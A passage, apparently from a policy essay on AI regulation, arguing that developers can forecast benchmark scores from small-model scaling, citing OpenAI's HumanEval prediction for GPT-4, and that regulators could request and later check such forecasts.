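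The developer is better placed to make that translation, because it can test its small models as well as measure their loss. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI accurately predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve in most of HumanEval, a programming test. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast. A regulator could ask for similar predictions on the tests it cares about most. It could also ask for a series showing how scores rise with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, which the formula for pre-training loss leaves out. Officials could then run the same tests on the finished model and compare the scores with the forecast.
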